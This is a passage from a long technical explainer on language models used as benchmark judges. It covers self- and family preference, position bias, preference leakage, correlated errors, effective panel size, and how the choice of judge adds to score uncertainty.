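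Awuni and colleagues also tested whether judges favour text they can easily predict. They recorded the probability each judge assigned to the first 400 characters of each answer. These probabilities correspond to a perplexity of about 2 for answers from the judge's own family and about 4 for the rest. When they added this measure to a regression that already accounted for quality, style and length, the coefficient for sharing a family fell 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

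The regression does not establish that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. In this type of regression, adding any variable that predicts the verdicts can change the other coefficients, even if it is unrelated to the other variables. Shared training could also make a judge both predict a text more easily and rate it higher, without either causing the other. Awuni and colleagues suggest a better test, which would vary how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same.

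The remaining coefficient of 0.116 was statistically significant, so predictability does not explain the whole association, at least when measured on the opening of each answer.

### Position reversals in the same data

The four judges also picked a different winner in an average of 55.4% of pairs when the two answers swapped places. The rate was 42.1% for Qwen, 47.3% for Llama, 53.4% for Yi and 78.8% for Gemma.

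Random error cannot explain why a judge contradicts itself more than 50% of the time when the two answers swap places. If a judge picks one answer with probability p regardless of order, its two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which peaks at 50% when p = 0.5. A judge that follows position can exceed this limit. If it picks whichever answer comes first with probability q, its two verdicts differ with probability q² + (1 − q)². Gemma's contradiction rate fits a judge that picks the first answer 88% of the time.

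If a judge's verdict reversed when the two answers were swapped, the pair counts as a tie. A habit of picking the first answer therefore can't create a family lift, but it can hide one, because a tie also discards any preference the judge had. On the pairs where the judges were consistent, the average lift was 21.1 points. This is no better as an estimate, because many more of those verdicts came from the Qwen judge than from the Gemma judge.

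### Changing who sits on the panel

Family preference affects a ranking most when some families have more judges than others. Suppose a second judge identical to A replaces judge B in the invented panel:

| | Candidate a | Candidate b | Candidate c |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 70 | 72 | 70 |
| Mean with judges A, B and C | 72 | 74 | 72 |
| Mean with judges A, A and C | 70.7 | 68.7 | 68.7 |

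Candidate a overtakes candidate b, although no answer has changed. The new panel is stricter, but it lowers every mean by the same 3.3 points, so only the family bonuses change the order. Two of the three judges now give candidate a 6 extra points each, which adds 4 to its mean. Candidate c's mean still gains 2, and candidate b's gains nothing because no judge from its family is left. Candidate a therefore leads b by 2 points, when without the bonuses it would trail by 2.

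In the real data, Awuni and colleagues used the verdicts of all four judges as a balanced reference. When one judge on a panel shared a family with one of the candidates, 18.5% of the pairwise outcomes differed from the reference (95% interval 16.4–20.8%). Removing one family from the balanced panel changed 2.2% to 13.4% of outcomes, depending on the family.

Family preference probably explains only part of the 18.5%, because any change of judges alters some verdicts. The Gemma judge alone disagreed with the balanced panel on 58.3% of outcomes, largely because it often picked the first answer, and the Qwen judge alone disagreed on 22.1%. Isolating the effect of family would require comparing panels of the same size with and without a family tie.

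Awuni and colleagues compare their 6.7-point lift with the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard, where the typical gap between adjacent models in the top ten was 1.09 points. The lift and the leaderboard's win rates are different quantities, so the comparison gives only a rough sense of scale, but it suggests that a panel with too many judges from one family could reorder models with similar scores.

### Newer and closed judges

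The four model families in *Who Judges Matters* date from 2024, and companies have since released several generations of stronger models. The study included no models with unpublished weights, such as Claude or the main GPT models. All its prompts were open-ended and in English.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested newer judges, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 clinical questions from US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told who wrote them. On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 positions closer to first than the other judges ranked those same answers. Every judge assigned the same eight ranks, so this difference can't be due to some judges being harsher than others.

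Ansari and colleagues also compared rankings of the answers from both models in a judge's family. On average, judges from that family placed these answers 1.27 positions closer to first than outside judges did. The researchers caution that this average includes the judges' own answers, so it does not isolate family preference. But if judges had favoured only their own answers, including the other model's answers should have cut the effect roughly in half. The effect stayed about the same, which suggests that judges favoured the other model's answers almost as much as their own.

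The judges also gave scores from 0 to 5, which would have been misleading on their own. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them 2.22 positions higher. Like judge A in the invented panel, it scored strictly but still favoured itself. The study's main gap is that physicians have not finished checking the answers, so some of the preference could reflect medical merit that the other judges missed.

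Other tests of recent models found less family preference. On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 overrated each other by only about half a point out of 100, after adjusting for how generous each judge was overall. The smallest Gemma 3 model overrated its two larger relatives by 5.8 and 8.5 points. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 judged descriptions of the inner workings of neural networks. Gemini was usually more lenient, including towards descriptions written with GPT-5.4, and neither judge consistently favoured its own family. With only two judges, that test could easily miss a small effect. None of these studies measured family preference in ratings of political bias.

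### Judges that make the same mistakes

A judge may also favour a candidate from another company if the two models tend to be wrong about the same things. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this kind of similarity as

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models would give the same answer, given their accuracy. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. By chance, both would be right on 64% of the questions and would choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so their expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is (90 − 65.3) ÷ (100 − 65.3) = 0.71. The full measure uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so it also accounts for how confident each choice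 was.

Goel and colleagues had 39 candidate models answer 8,707 difficult questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. The multiple-choice answers gave each candidate's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Nine judges decided whether the free-text answers were correct, without seeing the solutions. Judges tended to give higher scores to candidates more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score.

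Much of that correlation could come from ability. Good candidates deserve high scores, and they also resemble good judges because both tend to be right. After adjusting for accuracy, Goel and colleagues still found correlations of 0.35 to 0.65, all nine statistically significant. For example, Qwen2.5-72B scored the small Qwen2.5-7B at 71% and Llama 3.1 70B at 67%, although the small Qwen model had got only 41% right on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%.

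A shared mistake can be enough to produce this result, as with a judge's own wrong answers. The same could happen with political bias, though this is a guess, because Goel and colleagues tested only questions with right answers. If a judge and a candidate have both learned to discuss rent control only in terms of housing supply, the judge may not notice that an answer leaves out security for tenants.

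Similar topics or wording may matter less than similar mistakes. Awuni and colleagues measured the texts' overall similarity in meaning and style, which did not predict the judges' support.

### Judges related to a candidate's training data

Developers often train a model on another model's answers, and the new model may pick up the older one's habits. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge favours a "student" trained on the judge's own answers. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. The three original models then judged the students against one another.

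The preference leakage score compares two judges' win rates for the same student, so it is a kind of column comparison. Suppose a student wins 60% of its comparisons when its teacher judges and 40% when the rival student's teacher judges. The score is 20%, because 60% is 20% above the 50% average. Each reported score is the average for the two students in a pair.

For students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% when the base model was Mistral and 27.9% when it was Qwen. For students of GPT-4o and Llama, it was −0.1% with Mistral and 1.7% with Qwen, so these two teachers showed almost no extra preference for their own students, even though the teachers came from different companies.

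Li, Sun and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data:

| Relation of the judge to the model that wrote the data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The data-writing model had trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| A close relative, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo for GPT-4o | 2.8% |

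Distance within the family may be only part of the reason for the low score in the last row. GPT-3.5 Turbo is also a weaker judge, and more random verdicts would lower the score too.

The effect grew with the share of training data that came from the related model, and there was no threshold below which it disappeared. Training on the related model's choices between pairs of answers produced a score of only 5.2%. The judges could not recognise their students' answers better than chance, but a small classifier trained for the task identified the right student 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The students had therefore picked up traits that influenced the judges, even though the judges could not identify the source.

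Preference leakage was lowest for maths questions and higher for writing. It was also higher when judges cited fairness as a reason than when they cited completeness. GPT-4o sorted the questions and reasons into these groups, so the boundaries are rough, but the pattern suggests that preference leakage may be a particular problem for benchmarks of bias and tone.

In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect and did not find it. They trained two small models on dental hygiene lessons written by Claude Sonnet 5, then had five judges score the models. No judge met their criterion for favouring its own family or the source of the training data. The evaluation covered 200 scenarios and they describe it as preliminary, so it may have missed a modest preference.

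### Is a family the same as a brand?

Most studies define model families by name, so a Llama judge counts as related to a Llama candidate but not to a Qwen one. This is easy to apply, but it can group models that have little in common. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o share the GPT name, yet there was hardly any preference leakage between them.

An audit that groups models by brand can also treat two nearly identical models as independent judges of each other. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched on a third of those questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

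Across 349 models on one leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that pairs from the same company gave the same wrong answer 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, after adjusting for architecture, accuracy and other features. Sharing an architecture added 7.6 points. The average rate across all pairs was about 42%, so models from different companies also shared many mistakes. Among the frontier judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), errors were about as strongly correlated between models from different providers (0.42) as between Gemini models (0.40).

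Models can also be related through a shared base model or a shared training process, and a developer can change one while keeping the other. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) examined judges that work with images as well as text. Among four models built on Qwen, 9 of the 12 possible preferences for one another were positive. This is suggestive, but 9 or more would be positive about 7% of the time if each were a coin toss. LLaVA-1.5, from another line of models, favoured two successors that had inherited much of its training process.

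According to Pombal and colleagues, how best to define relatedness between models is an open question. Similarity in mistakes is a better measure than a shared brand name, but measuring it requires questions with right answers, and two models that agree about chemistry may differ about abortion. Text likelihood can be measured on any topic, but some companies do not provide the probabilities needed to calculate it. Shared training data may be the most important link, but developers seldom disclose what data they use.

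Comparing the brands of judge and candidate is therefore a reasonable first check for a bias benchmark, but different brands don't guarantee independence. If every judge scores every candidate, developers can also look for unexpectedly high double-centred residuals between judges and candidates of different brands. A Qwen judge that repeatedly favours one Mistral candidate deserves the same attention as one that favours another Qwen model, whatever the reason for the preference.

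## How many independent opinions does a panel hold?

Benchmarks use several judges so that no single judge's mistakes decide a score. In the invented panel, the errors in severity cancelled out because judge A was too strict and judge C was too lenient by the same amount. If both had been 10 points too strict, they would have lowered every panel mean by 6.7 points. A panel helps only to the extent that its judges make different mistakes, and studies of real panels have found that the judges' mistakes overlap heavily.

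### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical argument for panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. A group chooses between two options by majority vote, and one option is correct. Condorcet assumed that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that the voters are right or wrong independently of one another. The majority then becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%. For three judges who are each right 70% of the time,

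P(majority is right) = 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%.

Nine such judges would be right 90.1% of the time.

Judge models usually score an answer without seeing one another's verdicts, but this does not make them independent in Condorcet's sense. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, voters who never interact can still err together because they share influences, such as evidence or concepts. If a convincing witness lies in court, every juror may reach the wrong verdict without talking to the others. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that this kind of dependence is normal in courtrooms and in many expert panels. Judge models read the same answer and rubric, and they probably learned from much of the same text.

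Shared influences limit the accuracy of even a very large panel. Suppose 90% of answers are straightforward and each judge gets 80% of them right, while the other 10% are misleading and each judge gets only 30% of them right. A single judge is then right 75% of the time. As the panel grows, its majority becomes right on nearly all the straightforward answers but wrong on nearly all the misleading ones, so its accuracy approaches 90% rather than 100%.

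The theorem also requires decisions to be "correctness-apt", meaning that some fact makes them right or wrong. The judgment that an answer misquotes the law meets this condition, but the judgment that an answer is dismissive meets it only once someone has chosen a standard for judging it, such as the view of most readers.

### The case for juries of models

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument for panels of judge models. At the time, most benchmarks with a model judge used GPT-4. Verga and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with three smaller models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The panel took a majority vote on whether answers to factual questions were correct and averaged its scores on Chatbot Arena prompts.

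The first three columns below show agreement with human verdicts on factual questions, corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa). The last column shows the correlation between each judge's ranking of the candidates and the ranking from Chatbot Arena's users.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.817 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 | 0.817 |
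| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.883 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.883 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.917 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all four and cost less than a seventh as much. It also reduced the effect of individual judges' quirks. On a harder version of HotpotQA, the gap between the panel's accuracy scores and the human ones had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across candidates, lower than for any single judge. GPT-3.5 had the highest, at 6.1.

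GPT-4 was a weak baseline on the factual questions. The judges received the correct answer and only had to decide whether the candidate's answer contained it, and Verga and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 reasoned too much about this simple matching task. When they told it not to overthink, its agreement on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725, close to GPT-3.5 but still below the panel. None of the tasks measured bias or tone.

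### Effective panel size

Survey statisticians have a formula for how much information correlated answers contain. If k judges make errors of the same variance v, and r is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, then the variance of their average is v × [1 + (k − 1) × r] ÷ k. Independent judges would have a variance of v ÷ n. The effective panel size is the n that makes the two equal:

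effective panel size = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r].

Researchers find r on a task with right answers by marking each verdict 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, then correlating the judges' marks across the items. Nine judges count as nine independent opinions if r is 0, and as one if r is 1.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges:

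9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

With the same correlation, five judges count as 1.95 independent judges and a hundred count as 2.52. The equivalent number can never exceed 1 ÷ r, about 2.6, so nearly all the benefit comes from the first few judges.

The number of independent opinions on a panel matters when a benchmark tests whether one candidate is really better than another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* compared a test that counts every judge's vote as a separate observation with one that counts each item once. In the paper, ten judges with an average correlation of 0.21 were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. On one set of questions, the first test found a significant difference in 28% of simulated comparisons where the second did not. On maths questions, this happened in at most 2%.

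### Nine judges on a language task

Kohli's panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The main task was natural language inference, in which a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For example, if a woman is carrying a violin case into a concert hall, some people would say it follows that she is a musician, and others would say the sentence leaves it open.

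Kohli used three datasets with 100 human labels per item and treated the most common label as correct. He sampled 1,000 items from each, a third of them from the items people disagreed on most. In the third dataset, AlphaNLI, judges choose the better of two explanations for a pair of events. He also tested the panel on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers to a prompt.

| Dataset | Effective panel size | Accuracy of the panel | Accuracy of the best judge | Predicted accuracy of independent judges |
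|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The last column comes from a simulation in which judges with the same error patterns vote independently. It isn't a realistic goal, because some items are hard for every model. The simulation accounts for this only roughly, by sorting items into three groups according to how much people disagreed about them, so differences in difficulty within a group count as lost independence.

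Comparing the panel with its best member is also slightly unfair, because identifying the best judge requires the correct labels. Qwen3-32B was the most accurate on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. A developer who chose Claude for its SNLI result would have got 68.3% on MNLI, less than the panel's 72.0%.

This helps explain why the 2024 study was more favourable to panels. Its main baseline was GPT-4, so Kohli's description of it as a comparison with the average judge is not quite right. The panel also beat its own best member in three of the four tests in the table above, though only narrowly on the factual questions. Kohli's panel beat its average member too, since the nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI. Both studies fit the view that a panel is safer than a judge picked without evidence, but may do worse than one already shown to do well on the task. On Natural Questions, the 2024 panel's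 members were close in quality, so no strong judge could be outvoted by much weaker ones.

More complex ways of combining the votes did not help much. Kohli tried giving more accurate judges more weight and using the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's typical mistakes from the pattern of votes. At best, these two methods closed 11% of the gap between the panel and the simulated independent judges. On MNLI, weighting by accuracy raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%, while Dawid–Skene lowered it to 70.7%. Kohli also tried one method that models the judges' shared errors directly, but it was unstable, helping on RewardBench and hurting on AlphaNLI.

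Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors from 0.391 to 0.456, and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%. Removing a judge improved the panel's accuracy on MNLI in six of the nine possible cases.

### Thirty-two judges and three effective sizes

Kohli's effective size counts a verdict as wrong whenever it differs from the most common human label, however close the vote was. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) instead compares panels with the full distribution of human labels. It tests 32 models from ten companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the same three language datasets.

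One of their measures asks how many randomly chosen people would estimate the spread of human labels as accurately as the panel does:

error-matched size = expected squared error of one random person's label ÷ squared error of the panel's vote shares.

Suppose again that 60% of readers call the rent-control answer one-sided and 40% call it fair. The expected squared error of one reader's label is 1 − (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.48. If every judge labels the answer one-sided, the panel's squared error is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.32, so the panel is equivalent to 0.48 ÷ 0.32 = 1.5 readers, however many judges it has. If the judges split 80–20, the error falls to 0.08 and the panel is equivalent to six readers. The study averages both errors over all items before dividing.

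Another measure, the diversity-matched size, asks how many random people would deviate from the overall human split in as many different ways as the judges do. The results for each panel of 32 differ widely depending on which measure is used:

| Measure | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective size from right and wrong verdicts | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 | 1.68 |
| Error-matched size | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 | 1.49 |
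| Diversity-matched size | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 | 2.84 |

The diversity-matched size is always the largest because it ignores how far each judge is from people and whether the judges' deviations cancel out, both of which affect the panel's error. Judges can be wrong in different ways and still have an average far from the human one. Li, Yu and Li constructed an example with four judges in which changing votes raised this kind of diversity by 14% and the panel's squared error by 25%.

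The toxicity test comes closest to measuring tone. It used 1,000 online comments, each labelled by at least 50 people, and a different set of 32 judges. The figure of 2.84 is the highest of the three, but for estimating what share of readers would find a comment toxic, the panel was equivalent to only about one and a half people. The sample contained equal numbers of comments from five levels of toxicity, so disputed comments were probably more common than in ordinary use.

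More judges of the same kind would add little. On the language datasets, 32 judges already reached 94–96% of the error-matched size expected from an unlimited number.

### Choosing judges for their differences

Li, Yu and Li started with the five or seven most accurate judges on each of the four datasets and searched for better panels that differed by one or two members. In all eight cases, they found a panel that was both more diverse and more accurate. Diversity-matched size rose by 24.8–56.0%, and accuracy by 0.10–1.10 percentage points. The judges they removed ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, while the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd, so several of the strongest judges were evidently adding much the same information.

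The new panels also estimated the spread of human labels better, and their error-matched sizes were 11–33% higher. On the toxicity comments, the panel of the five most accurate judges had a diversity-matched size of 1.72. Replacing two of its judges raised that size by about half.

The accuracy gains are much less certain than the gains in diversity. Li, Yu and Li tested the new panels on the same 1,000 items they used to choose them, and a gain of 0.10 points means only one more item judged correctly. The search covered 3,645 possible panels of five and 6,475 of seven, so a few would look slightly more accurate by luck. The safest conclusion is that replacing one or two redundant judges need not reduce accuracy. Anyone using this method for a benchmark should choose the panel on one set of labelled items and test it on another.

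### Different providers and different errors

Developers often choose judges from different companies to make a panel more independent. This can dilute family preference, but the judges may still make the same mistakes. In Kohli's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most correlated errors of any pair, at 0.60. The average correlation was only 0.047 higher for pairs from the same family than for pairs from different families.

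*Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports the same problem among newer models. The table shows its results on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench and 300 from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences.

| Panel | RewardBench: effective size | RewardBench: majority accuracy | Safety: effective size | Safety: majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 2.77 | 70.5% | 2.32 | 69.0% |
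| Three Gemini models | 1.64 | 88.2% | 1.82 | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 1.41 | 93.3% | 1.37 | 68.0% |
| All eleven models | 3.83 | 91.5% | 3.11 | 71.3% |

The three models from three companies were less independent than the three Gemini models. Adding small open-weight models to the frontier models raised the effective size much more, because the two groups tended to fail on different items. But a larger effective size did not always mean better verdicts. On RewardBench, the three strongest models alone were more accurate than all eleven. On the safety pairs, all eleven were more accurate, but the difference of 3.3 points amounts to only ten pairs.

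Some of the correlation among strong judges may come from mistakes in the labels. Suppose two judges each make independent mistakes on 5% of pairs, and 3% of the reference labels are wrong. On most of the wrongly labelled pairs, both judges are right but are marked wrong. These label errors alone would produce a correlation of about 0.33 between the judges' measured errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that reversing up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation, but that test used the open-weight judges, which were wrong so often that a few bad labels made little difference.

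Effective size can also rise as a panel's verdicts get worse. In another experiment, the researchers reversed labels on pairs where judges with a strong position bias already supported the other answer, which made the majority verdict wrong. The effective size rose from 3.4 to 6.0, while the accuracy of the verdicts with the most support fell to 79%. When one group of judges is wrong and the rest are right, their errors move in opposite directions, which lowers the average correlation. A benchmark therefore needs to report the panel's accuracy alongside its effective size.

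### What unanimity shows

A unanimous verdict is better evidence than a split one, but it is weaker than it looks. On MNLI, all nine of Kohli's judges agreed on the label for 319 items, and 90.9% of those labels were correct. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was correct only 63.1% of the time. However, independent judges with the same error patterns would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02% of the 319 items, while the real panel was wrong on 9.1%.

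In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) studied unanimous mistakes about facts. They took true claims from FEVER, a dataset of statements with supporting evidence, and made 300 false claims by changing a number and 300 by changing a name. Three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families judged whether each claim was true, without any reference text.

The judges tended to miss the same false claims, with correlations of 0.40 for numbers and 0.37 for names. Zhou and Lin excluded claims that were too obscure by counting unanimous mistakes only on those GPT-4o had recognised as false. All three judges accepted 15.9% of the false numbers, 3.13 times the rate expected from independent judges. All three accepted 3.1% of the false names, 18.13 times the expected rate. False numbers were still the bigger practical problem because the judges missed far more of them.

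Many evaluation systems ask a person to check an item when the judges disagree. Zhou and Lin point out that this cannot catch a mistake that every judge makes. Larger judges did not solve the problem. On 190 false scientific claims, the small panel was unanimously wrong 10 times and a panel of larger models 21 times.

Giving the small judges a trusted reference text eliminated their unanimous mistakes on the numbers, the names and the scientific claims. But the references helped only with errors that they could expose. Of 300 self-contradictory claims, a majority of the judges accepted 4 without references and 42 with them, perhaps because the judges were checking each claim against the text and overlooked the claim's own contradiction.

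No comparable reference exists for tone. To help judges detect one-sided coverage, a benchmark could give them a list of the main arguments on each side, which might reveal an omission they would all have missed. Someone would still have to choose the arguments, and a slanted list would bias every judge in the same direction.

### From language inference to bias and tone

Most of these figures come from tasks where the most common human label counts as correct. But the formula for effective size applies to any average, and the reasons for shared errors apply to bias as much as to language inference. Models trained on similar text may treat similar political positions as normal. The two tests closest to tone and alignment also gave small effective sizes: 1.68 for 32 judges on the toxicity comments, and between 1.37 and 3.11 on the safety pairs, depending on the panel. Neither test measured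 political bias, and people rather than models wrote the toxicity comments.

The exact figure of about two judges does not carry over to political bias, where people often disagree and a "wrong" verdict may be the minority view. All nine of Kohli's judges missed the most common label on 51 MNLI items, and 36 of these came from the third of items on which people disagreed most. On average, 35% of people had chosen the panel's label. Disagreement among people does not fully explain the panel's small effective size, which was still only 2.67 on items where at least 80% of people agreed. But for political bias, a correlation between judges' errors could reflect both real blind spots and reasonable judgments that most raters did not share.

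Shared errors also appear on rubrics with graded scales. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge, and found that their errors were correlated. Possible causes include applying the rubric too literally, failing to apply conventions that the human raters followed, and giving top marks too rarely, but the study could not separate them. A clearer rubric might fix the first two for the whole panel, but adding another judge would not.

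The overlap probably differs between criteria in the same benchmark. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports fairly high agreement among judges on visible features, such as whether a model refused a request, but weak agreement on cultural sensitivity. It also notes that simple agreement exaggerates consistency when one verdict is much more common than the other, because judges then often agree by chance.

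Judges can disagree even when they notice the same things. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), 19 judges compared pairs of answers both overall and on specific attributes. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute judgments, compared with 91.9% when they chose the same winner. They seem to have seen much the same strengths and weaknesses but weighted them differently. Judges on such a panel could therefore disagree about which answer is more biased and still all miss the same loaded word.

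Shared errors can also distort the differences between candidates. Kim and colleagues found that judges on a question-answering benchmark underrated candidates more accurate than themselves and overrated less accurate ones. The overrating occurred because judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake. Similarly, if all the judges on a panel overlook the same point, they may give a candidate no credit for covering it, and averaging their scores will not restore that credit.

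An error that every judge makes on every item is even harder to detect, because the correlation formula subtracts each judge's average error before comparing the judges. Suppose nine judges all place every answer 10 points too far to the left, and their remaining errors are unrelated. The formula gives an effective panel size of nine, but the panel's average is still 10 points off. The error-matched size of Li, Yu and Li counts this constant error, which makes it more suitable for a bias benchmark. However, it requires ratings from many people on each item, and any political lean those people share carries over into the measure.

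## How uncertain is a score once the choice of judges is counted?

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen 2.5 7B scored 8.39 ± 0.16 on MT-Bench with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, and 6.10 ± 0.20 with GPT-5.2 as the judge. The gap of 2.29 points, on a ten-point scale, is much larger than either error bar. Neither error bar includes the uncertainty that comes from the choice of judge.

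### Why more items do not help

An error bar starts from the standard error, which estimates how far an average would typically move if the benchmark used a new sample of similar items:

standard error = standard deviation of the item scores ÷ √(number of items).

The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score, and quadrupling the number of items halves its width. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) also measures the noise from a model giving different answers to the same question. The error bar is more complete with this noise included, but it still leaves out uncertainty from the judge.

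Suppose a candidate's scores on 400 items have a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error from the items is 20 ÷ √400 = 1.0. Suppose also that three judges scored the answers, and that the severity of such judges has a standard deviation of 6 points. The choice of judges adds a standard error of 6 ÷ √3 = 3.5, however many items there are. The two errors are independent, so their squares add, and the total standard error is √(1.0² + 3.5²) = 3.6.

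| Items | Judges | Error from items | Error from judges | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 3 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| 1,600 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 400 | 12 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 12 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.6 |

Quadrupling the number of items barely changes the total error. The first and last designs both use 1,200 judgments per candidate, but the one with more judges has the smaller error.

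These figures assume that the judges are independent and that the spread of 6 points is known. Judges on real panels are often not fully independent, as was the case with Kohli's nine. Three judges are also too few to estimate the spread precisely. If they are the only evidence for it, and severities follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval for the true spread runs from about 3 to 38 points.

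### Splitting the error into its sources

Educational testing has a method for this problem, generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and his colleagues set out in 1972. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, describes its two steps. The first, a G-study, collects scores in a crossed design and splits their variance among the items, the judges, the wording of the judge's prompt and the interactions between these. In an item-by-judge interaction, a judge is unusually strict on particular items, such as those about policing. In a prompt-by-judge interaction, a new wording makes one judge stricter and another more lenient.

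The second step, a D-study, projects the error of a design that nobody has run yet. It divides each part of the variance by the number of things that the design averages over. For N items, M judges and V prompt wordings,

error variance = item ÷ N + judge ÷ M + prompt ÷ V + (item × judge) ÷ (N × M) + (item × prompt) ÷ (N × V) + (prompt × judge) ÷ (V × M) + remainder ÷ (N × V × M).

Here "item × judge" denotes an interaction, not a product. Adding items reduces only the terms with N in the denominator, so the judge, prompt and prompt-by-judge terms stay the same.

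The choice of judge can add much more variance to a score than all other sources. For MT-Bench with 80 items and one judge, Zhu and colleagues attribute over 94% of the variance in each candidate's average score to the choice of judge. By their figures, the standard error of Qwen 2.5 7B's score rises from about 0.2 points to 1.0 when the choice of judge is counted.

The choice of judge model can account for a large share of the variance in scores even when the error in points is small. Vaugrante and Hagendorff combined ten judge models with three prompts and four rating scales, and the judge model was the largest source of variation. But the average scores differed from human ones by only 0.07 points for sentiment and 0.16 for toxicity, on a scale from 1 to 7. The judges rated single sentences, which are simpler than whole answers to political questions, so a benchmark has to measure the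 variation due to the judge model on its own task.

### Messing's analysis of AILuminate

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied this approach to AILuminate, a benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons that tests whether a model's answers are safe in 12 categories of hazard, such as hate speech and self-harm. Messing gave 36 demonstration prompts to four models: Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek Chat v3.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. He dropped three refusals, which left 141 answers. Three judge models then classified each answer as safe or unsafe under different wordings of the instructions.

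| Source | Share of the variance in the average score |
|---|---|
| Choice of judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between items in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Item-by-judge interaction | 16.7% |
| Prompt-by-judge interaction | 12.4% |
| Everything else | 6.3% |

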